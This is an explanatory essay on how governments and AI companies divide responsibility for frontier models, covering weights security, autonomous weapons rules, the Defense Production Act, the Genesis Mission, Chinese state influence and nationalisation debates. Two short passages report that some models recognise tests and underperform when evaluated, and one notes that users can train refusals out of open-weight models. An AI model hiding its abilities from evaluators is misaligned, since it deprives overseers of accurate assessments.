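# How governments and AI companies share responsibility for autonomous systems and security, and how states deal with allies and rivals

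## What do governments and AI companies each need from the other?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while governments hold the powers over war, espionage and diplomacy. They therefore share responsibility for keeping these systems secure and deciding how far the systems may act without a person in charge. In the United States, home to most of the leading companies, this arrangement rests more on contracts, voluntary agreements and executive orders than on statute. China also has leading companies. Most other governments depend on models they neither build nor control.

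### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code or interpreting images, while older AI programs did one job each.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers make an AI model. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, which consists of layers of nodes joined by connections of varying strength. Whenever the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts those strengths. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result,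 for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The connection strengths, or weights, are numbers, and the file that holds them is for practical purposes the model.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file that contains its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. This is why security officials are concerned with the weights. A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which involves querying a stronger "teacher" model and training a "student" model on its outputs.

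Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block some uses. They work best when the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers reach the model over the internet, because the company can then watch for misuse, update its filters and cut off an account. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them this way, through a programming interface. Many of the rest were open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or see what people do with it, and a skilled user can train the refusals out of it.

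Training also limits what a developer can promise. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't read its code to find out what it will do. Engineers in other safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This matters a good deal to armies, which are used to buying equipment with a known failure rate.

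### Autonomous weapons and AI agents

Two sorts of autonomous system come up in dealings between companies and states, and the rules for them differ.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, so the wording most people cite comes from a US defense department directive. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as some guided missiles, a person selects the target or specific group of targets and the weapon carries out the attack. A human-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person watches and can stop it. The directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance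 for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts supervised weapons as autonomous too.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether a person selects the target, and it is less sharp than it looks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the phrase "specific target groups". It is unclear how the Pentagon interprets the phrase, which could in theory cover a drone whose computer vision picks out a particular formation. A similar difficulty arises with a frontier model that doesn't control a weapon. Suppose the model reads surveillance reports and proposes a list of targets, which an officer approves one by one. The officer has selected each target, so a weapon that then strikes it is semi-autonomous at most. But people tend to accept an automated system's proposals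 without much scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias, so the officer may exercise little judgment.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. It may create files, take actions on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents. Most agents do office work or write software, but an agent with the right skills can also search a computer network for weaknesses and exploit them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the weapons directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace or to unarmed platforms. It would therefore not cover an agent that disabled a power grid, however severe the damage.

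### What companies have

Companies have the models that governments need. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to academia and five to collaborations between the two, which leaves two for all other organisations, including governments. The count covers models selected by the research group Epoch AI and is not a census, but no plausible correction would change industry's large lead. Companies also employ most of the people who know how to build such models, so a ministry that wanted to build its own would have to hire them away.

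Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The capacity of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private ones grew 2.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines, reports that the largest in March 2025, owned by the company xAI, used 200,000 AI chips and had cost $7 billion in hardware.

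Ownership figures need careful reading because Epoch AI counts machines that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. A developer that rents may keep its most valuable file in a building another company owns, so a government that wants to protect the file has to talk to at least two companies.

Knowledge of how a model fails is the asset outsiders find hardest to replace. The developer knows what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues call this gap an information asymmetry, and add that leading companies use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. Disclosure has been shrinking. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of 80 of 95 models did not release their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the size of several of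 their largest models. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold such details, since information that helps an auditor can also help a competitor or a thief.

AI companies don't know everything a government would want to know about their models. Some models can distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated. Even a company that shares all its test results may therefore give the government an incomplete account.

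### What only states have

A company can buy guards, lawyers and very good security engineers. It cannot buy the following.

| What a state holds | What a company cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Lawful use of force | Arrest a thief, or break into an attacker's computers to disable them |
| Intelligence on attackers | Learn what a foreign service plans before it reaches the company's own network |
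| Security clearances | Let its staff see classified warnings, or work on classified systems |
| Power to compel | Oblige a competitor to take the same precautions, or force a witness to produce documents |
| Authority to make treaties | Bind a foreign government, or negotiate over what that government's spies may do |

The whole AI industry also depends on states to keep the peace in the Taiwan Strait, because one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Companies have no means of keeping that peace themselves.

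The powers in the table belong to many agencies, which do not always agree. A few of them recur:

- The Pentagon is the US defense department, which since September 2025 has also styled itself the Department of War.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
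- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in the British science and technology department, does similar work for the British government.

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre so became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though CAISI remains the more familiar name. US government documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, whereas AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

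### Why neither side's incentives suffice

A company that loses control of a model loses sales and damages its reputation, but other people may suffer much more. If a thief uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm, which economists would call an externality.

Suppose a security measure costs an AI company $30 million and lowers the chance of a theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, the measure saves the company $20 million on average. A company that considers only its own finances will decline it, even though the average saving for society as a whole, including the company, is $120 million. Nobody knows the true figures, and the harm to others is especially hard to estimate. But the company will underinvest in security whenever that harm is large and the company doesn't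 have to pay for it.

Courts could in principle make a developer pay for harm its system causes. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law is adequate for this, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application and the user. Competition also discourages testing, because a developer that delays a release to test more may lose customers to one that does not.

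Companies do take some precautions. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Large customers prefer suppliers that do not leak information, and many engineers care about the risks themselves. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

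Governments have weaknesses of their own that count against simply putting them in charge, most obviously a lack of expertise. Major legislation takes years, while the best models improve from month to month, so rules can become outdated in the meantime. For example, several governments tied obligations to the amount of computing power a developer uses in training. Developers then found that they could improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers, which such a rule does not measure.

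Governments also compete with one another, and a state that fears falling behind may be as reluctant as any company to slow down for safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties evaluating models for national security risks, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring US dominance of international standards. The safety and competitive aims need not always conflict, but having both gives the centre some reason to be lenient with the companies it tests.

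A government may also misuse what it buys, because it runs police forces and intelligence agencies as well as a military. A model that can sort intercepted messages from a battlefield can also sort citizens' messages, at a scale that once required a huge clerical staff. Courts and legislatures restrain such uses, but they tend to act late, and secrecy hides much of the activity from them.

Some people want companies to write limits into their contracts because the developer knows where the model is unreliable, and its refusal may be the only check that operates before the harm. The serious objection is that a company answers to its owners, voters did not choose it, and a commander cannot plan around a tool whose supplier may object partway through an operation. This disagreement led Trump to order federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using technology from Anthropic, a US developer. The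 Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute.

### The contrast with nuclear technology

People who think about AI and national security often compare AI with the history of the atomic bomb, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two cases differ.

The US government built the atomic bomb in a secret wartime programme and kept control of the technology afterwards. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb possible) under government control and allowed no private commercial use. The NRC, the present US nuclear regulator, calls the result "a virtual government monopoly" in its history of the period. Information about nuclear weapon design was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person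 had never worked for the government.

Private industry entered later, on the state's terms. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954. Companies hesitated, partly because they feared the cost of an accident, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability.

With AI, companies came first. They developed frontier models largely with private money and sold them to the public, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Governments came later, as customers and, in some countries, as regulators. A government that wanted a monopoly now would have to take the technology away from its owners and users, and from foreign developers beyond its reach. Model weights are also harder to guard than fissionable material, which is scarce and can be counted. A thief can copy weights over a network and leave the original in place, so the owner may not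 notice the theft. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because they are physical, expensive and come mostly from one manufacturer, but millions of them are already in use.

The state therefore cannot rely on ownership, as it did in 1946, and has to share four duties with companies. The first is limiting what soldiers, spies and police may do with a model, which takes both legal authority and an understanding of where the model fails. The second is guarding the weights, which are on company premises but attract foreign intelligence services. The third is testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and some of those tests draw on classified weapons knowledge that few developers have. The fourth is responding when a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software or breaks into a system it should have left alone. The developer can shut off access within minutes,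 but only a government can tell another government that the intrusion was not an attack.

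## What forms can a partnership between government and AI companies take?

A government and an AI company can divide those four duties under several legal arrangements, most of them older than AI. These range from a promise that either side may drop to state ownership. The table shows how each usually works in the United States.

| Form | Who owns the model | Who directs the work | Who is liable for harm | Who sees secrets | How either side leaves |
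|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Company | Company | Company | Each side sees what the other chooses to show | Either stops when it likes |
| Purchase contract | Company; the government buys a right to use it | Company builds; government chooses among the uses the contract allows | Company, less so where it followed government specifications | Company staff with clearances, for classified work | The term ends, or the government cancels |
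| Licence with resident inspectors | Company | Company, within the regulator's rules | Company, sometimes up to a legal cap | Inspectors see the company's secrets | Company gives up the activity, or the regulator revokes the licence |
| Consortium | Members, or the consortium itself | A board of members, with the government as a funder | Whoever the founding agreement names | Members share some results and keep the rest | A member withdraws, or the government stops paying |
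| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Government, as a rule | Government sets the tasks; contractor manages the staff | Largely the government, which indemnifies the contractor | Cleared staff on both sides | The contract ends and a new contractor takes over |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Company | Government, for the work it orders | Company, with protection for what the order required | Depends on the order | Company can only sue; government can withdraw the order |
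| State ownership | Government | Government | Government | Cleared staff and officials | Staff can resign; government can sell |

### How the older forms have worked

The testing agreements between CAISI and AI developers are voluntary. They need no legislation, and a company may talk more freely to a tester that cannot punish it. But the company can withdraw when a test goes badly. It has some reason to stay, since withdrawing would strengthen the case for compulsory testing.

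A purchase contract gives the government a customer's leverage, which is modest when the company has millions of other customers. The contract can also shift liability away from the company. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this would apply to a frontier model, because nobody can write a precise specification for a neural network's behaviour.

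Nuclear power is the usual example of a licensed industry with resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant, and they can enter the control room on any day, though they don't run the reactor. In 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. An inspector at an AI company could notice that staff had skipped a test or were already using an untested model internally. Deciding whether the model was safe would be harder, because reactor rules rest on well-understood physics, while an AI regulator would have to rely on tests that some models can recognise as tests.

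Sematech, a consortium of 14 American chip companies founded in 1987, is the best-known attempt to get competitors to do research together with public money. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they did not want to give rivals their best methods, so Sematech turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership reduced the companies' combined research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that they had been duplicating one another's work. Three members left within a few years. AI companies might behave similarly, sharing security tools and tests for dangerous abilities while keeping their training methods to themselves.

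People who propose a "CERN for AI" are referring to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. Some want an open research institute, and others want a guarded site where a group of states would build frontier models. CERN is a poor fit for the guarded version because its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. It also spends only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, a fraction of what xAI paid for the hardware of its largest machine.

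In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and sets the mission while an outside organisation employs the scientists. The US Department of Energy runs 16 of its 17 national laboratories this way. A group that includes the University of California manages Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and a Honeywell subsidiary manages Sandia, which engineers the weapons' non-nuclear parts. The contractor can pay more than the civil service. Most of the scientists stay when a new contractor takes over, so the government can replace a contractor without losing their expertise.

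Much of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, worked like this too. The University of California ran Los Alamos. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford and ran it until 1946. The government covered DuPont's costs, paid it a fee of one dollar and protected it against liability. The project belongs in the bottom row of the table because the state owned the plants, the materials and the product. A "Manhattan Project for AI" would therefore probably employ many of the same people as today's companies, with the government as their client.

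When the state indemnifies a contractor against the cost of accidents, the contractor has less financial reason to prevent them, so the government has to supervise it more closely.

### One test result under three arrangements

Suppose developers finish a new model and test whether it helps untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus. Without the model, 2 in 100 volunteers write a plan that experts consider workable, compared with 30 in 100 who use it. Extra safeguards reduce the latter figure to 6 in 100. A competitor expects to release a similar model next month.

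Under a purchase contract, the company decides whether to release the model, delay it or add more safeguards. The government can refuse its own copy, but it has no right to stop sales to anyone else. Unless the contract requires the company to report such results, the government may never learn of this one. Officials can still ask for a delay, and a company that wants future contracts may agree.

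Under a licence, the regulator decides, and the parties argue about whether 6 in 100 is acceptable. Unless a threshold has been set beforehand, the company will challenge a refusal in court as arbitrary. The regulator would take much of the blame for an attack but lose almost nothing from a delay, which inclines it to refuse, though fear of falling behind China could push it to approve. If the licence covers only public release, the company can keep using the model internally, where a thief could still steal it. The United States has no such licence, and the bills in Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model had not become law by early December 2026.

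When a state laboratory tests a model, the department that owns the laboratory decides what to do with the model, with advice from the laboratory's director. Officials would probably classify the result. The department may never have planned a public release, so in practice it decides which agencies can use the model. A result that counts against release could make the model more attractive to officials who study enemy weapons, and perhaps to some who want such weapons themselves. A congressional committee might learn of this, but independent scientists could not check the test.

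The licence is the only one of the three forms that gives the decision to someone who neither sells the model nor wants to use it. It works only if the regulator can understand the test, which is hard while most of the experts work for the companies.

### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president give orders to a private company without the government buying it. Congress passed the act in September 1950 for the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I covers orders to companies and Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to set up voluntary agreements with industry.

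The original DPA also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The DPA can therefore make a company serve the government but cannot transfer it to the state. A president who tried to seize a company without a statute would face a precedent against it. When Harry Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure within two months.

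In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required AI developers to report on training and safety tests, relying on the information-gathering power in Title VII. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its model Claude. He probably had the much stronger Title I in mind. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out what that could mean in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

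Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers, for products the company already sells. Agencies do this regularly, including for software, and few lawyers doubt that it is legal. The president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

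The reach of the allocation power depends on what the government demands. Suppose it wants the existing model without the usage limits in the company's contract. Officials would argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale differ. The company would reply that its limits are part of the service, so the government is asking for something the company doesn't sell to anyone. A federal regulation lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein regards the question as open but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favours the government.

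The government has a weaker case if it instead demands that the company retrain the model to remove its refusals, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. That case arose under a vaguer law, so the government would have a stronger argument under the Defense Production Act (DPA), but Rozenshtein still expects judges to hesitate. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether a developer's training choices count as expression protected by free-speech law, which no court has settled.

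The statute also restricts when the president can use Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A model is hard to call scarce because it is so easy to copy, but the computing capacity to run it could more plausibly meet the test.

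Defying an order risks criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat of an order may secure compliance even if the legal argument for it would fail. In this case, Lawfare reported, the administration apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week and turned to a supply-chain risk designation. Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected that Congress did not pass the act to help officials "extort American companies", and warned that misuse would destroy its bipartisan support (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

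Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the act as a wartime law that has become a general tool of economic intervention under both parties. The same broad interpretation would help a president either subsidise AI companies or command them.

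Congress may narrow the act. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The existing act was due to expire on September 30, but a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of the autumn's stopgap spending law extended it, probably to December 11, when most of the draft's other extensions end. If the act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though existing ones continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

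### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI, combines several of the lighter forms of partnership. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Its stated goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The Genesis Mission began with voluntary agreements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia, AMD and Palantir among the signatories. Almeida's *DOE Recruits 24 AI Giants for Genesis Mission, From OpenAI to NVIDIA* (2026) describes the documents as memorandums of understanding, which normally record intentions and do not oblige anyone to spend money. In February 2026 the department added a consortium. It gives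 members a single point of access, arranges agreements among them and tracks projects, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). The department also published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges for the mission.

In October 2026 eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits for computing time (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The total is a poor measure of what the companies are giving up. A credit costs its donor less than its face value if the machines would otherwise stand idle, and it gets scientists used to the donor's products.

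A $293 million round of public funding for research teams required large teams to include a company, and Wilkinson notes that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations in the first 278 awards. By October the total was 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Applicants had submitted more than 5,000 proposals (EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026)). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

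GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* reports that the executive order told the energy secretary to create ways of working with outside partners that have advanced AI, data or computing power. The order also called for standard agreements, rules on who owns and may sell the resulting inventions, and vetting of the people involved. The companies keep their models, while the government keeps its laboratories and controls access to its scientific data, which is what the companies most want. The mission gives the government no say over when a company releases a frontier model and places no general safety duty on the partners.

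Either side can leave the partnership fairly easily for now, but that may change as laboratories build their work around donated tools. When the credits run out, laboratories will have to pay for the tools or rebuild their work without them. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, the official in charge, rejects reports that his office has diverted other research funds to the mission. After one year, the published figures cover projects and pledges, and it is too early to say whether science has become more productive.

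### China's companies and the state

Private companies also build most of China's leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up and Alibaba is a listed company. They choose their own research, compete hard on price and often publish their models' weights. The state influences them through registration, procurement and investment, and also because they know it could intervene much more.

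Registration is the form closest to a licence. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators test the model and the company waits for their approval before launching, although the Chinese term means only "filing". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 services.

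These tests mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. They were not designed to check whether a model can break into a power grid. The measures also exempt research and internal use that doesn't reach the Chinese public, so a company may train and run a dangerous model privately without filing anything. China has had checks before public release for longer than the United States, but it designed them mainly to control speech.

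"Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work and finding civilian uses for military research. Xi Jinping has chaired a commission for it since 2017. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military from 2023 and 2024. They found something closer to ordinary procurement than American officials suggest when they describe the policy, as they sometimes do, as if every Chinese company worked for the army. State-owned defence groups and their institutes won the most contracts, but about three-quarters of the suppliers with two or more contracts reported no state ownership, so the army evidently wants private suppliers and has to buy from them.

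The legal background is different, though. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to powers the state already had. A company could hardly test the limits of those powers in public, since China has no independent courts that could rule in its favour. No Chinese AI developer is known to have openly refused to let the army use its model for a particular purpose.

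The Chinese state also invests in companies. In 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in early 2025 it set up an AI fund with 60 billion yuan. It also buys very small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

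Chinese companies therefore have a good deal of independence in daily business but little protection if the leadership changes its mind. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a cycle in which regulators leave technology companies alone for years and then crack down. In November 2020 they halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant two days before trading was due to begin. In September 2025 the internet regulator also reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A foreign government that deals with a Chinese AI company should probably assume that the company makes its own plans but could not refuse a determined order from Beijing.

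### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the US government would probably gain control of AI companies gradually, through "soft nationalisation", rather than take them over outright. For example, the military becomes a large customer, then some staff need security clearances, then the government sets rules for guarding model weights and asks to test each model before release. Each step has a sensible reason, but after enough of them the company can no longer make important decisions alone, even though it still has private shareholders.

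Some American policy since 2025 fits this description. The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions. In June 2026 Trump spoke warmly of partial public ownership of AI companies, calling it a "partnership". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the views of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In a *Time* interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies but said of taking stakes, "I might." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might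 take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Owning shares in a company is different from controlling it, however. The Intel stake is large but came without a seat on the board. The US Steel share is worth almost nothing as an investment but gives the government a veto. A 5% holding in OpenAI would bring the public some of the profits but would hardly affect what happens after a bad test result.

Government ownership of shares could even make matters worse. If a company is worth $1 trillion and a six-month delay would cut its value by a tenth, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion by ordering the delay. That is small for a national budget, but officials who had promised voters a return would notice the loss.

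Supporters of a gradual approach can argue that nobody yet knows how dangerous frontier models will become, and that small steps let a government learn before it commits. The objection is that no legislature votes on the arrangement as a whole. Mike Masnick's Techdirt column *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks Republicans for accepting state holdings they would have called socialism under a Democrat. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) observes that calls for central control accompany every major information technology, and opposes them for AI.

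### Full state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security case for a state project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that AI far more capable than humans would decide the military balance between states, and thought start-ups could not keep the weights of such AI from Chinese spies. He argued that a government project could use guarded sites and cleared staff, and would put decisions under a chain of command that answers to an elected president. It could also end the race among American companies, and might then use some of its lead to work on safety.

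In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes the same remedy from the left. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few very rich owners. The externality that weakens private control supports both arguments.

The most serious reply is that government ownership could concentrate too much power. A government already controls the army, the police and the tax office. If it also owned the only frontier models, its leaders would need far less cooperation from soldiers and officials, who can sometimes stop an abuse by refusing to take part. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded in 2024 that the West probably should not have a single AI project, chiefly for this reason. Separate companies make it easier for courts, journalists and worried employees to challenge abuses. Private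 control is not obviously safe either, since a company that pulled far enough ahead could concentrate power with fewer legal checks.

Opponents also expect a state project to lose people. A state that took over a company would acquire its model weights and buildings but could not stop the staff from resigning. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, found that in 2022 slightly more of the leading researchers at American institutions had come from China than from the United States. Many of those from China would struggle to get a security clearance, and other researchers would not want to work on weapons. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision.

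A state project might also be slower, though this is less certain. Security clearances and public purchasing take months, and a secret project would lose the corrections that come from hundreds of millions of users. But the Manhattan Project tested a bomb less than three years after the army took charge. It had wartime priority, enormous funds and one clear goal, whereas developing a general-purpose model is a much less clearly defined task. Some who favour state control would welcome a slower pace, so the objection about speed is weaker against people who mainly fear an accident than against Aschenbrenner.

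Security seems the strongest argument for state control, but it supports stricter guarding more than state ownership. A government can impose clearances, guarded buildings and outside inspection on a private company, as it already does with firms that build nuclear submarines. Ending the race among American companies would take something closer to full control, or a rule binding all of them, and it would not change the race with China. A takeover would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and investors value the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars each.

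## Who decides what the military may do with a company's AI?

Several layers of rules and technical controls limit what the US military can do with a frontier model. The government controls the upper layers and the company controls most of the lower ones, though the division depends on who runs the computers.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and custom | States acting together | Courts act after the harm, if at all |
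| Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary | Defense secretary, without Congress | Covers only weapons, and officials can waive its review |
| Contract | The Pentagon and the company | Both, by agreement; the Pentagon can also cancel | Most of the text is secret |
| Usage policy | Company | Company, at any time | A negotiated contract normally overrides it |
| Safeguards in the model | Company, unless the Pentagon holds the weights | Whoever can retrain the model or alter its filters | They block some lawful requests and miss some forbidden ones |
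| Monitoring in use | Whoever can read the logs | Whoever runs the network | A log records a request but not its purpose |

### The law of war

The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. These duties fall on people. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon also holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, rather than the software.

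A court judges an officer by what he or she could reasonably have known at the time. If a model misreads aerial images in haze, and nobody has warned the officer who relies on it, the officer has probably committed no crime, and perhaps nobody else has either. Knowledge of a model's faults therefore matters legally as well as practically, and the developer has most of it.

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, though states have discussed one for years. US law also does not prohibit the Pentagon from using them in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

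### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It permits such weapons under certain conditions, including that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive never defines "appropriate". The usual defence is that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles has to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot, so the human judgment lies in deciding when to switch it on. That is reasonable for a ship at sea, but the directive's wording could also cover a drone that spends hours hunting for targets over a town. Allies use other phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website,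 British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" but adds that the human involvement should suit the context.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. Before troops receive it, the same officials decide again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers look at whether the weapon is legal, how it performs in realistic tests and what happens if it loses contact with its operators.

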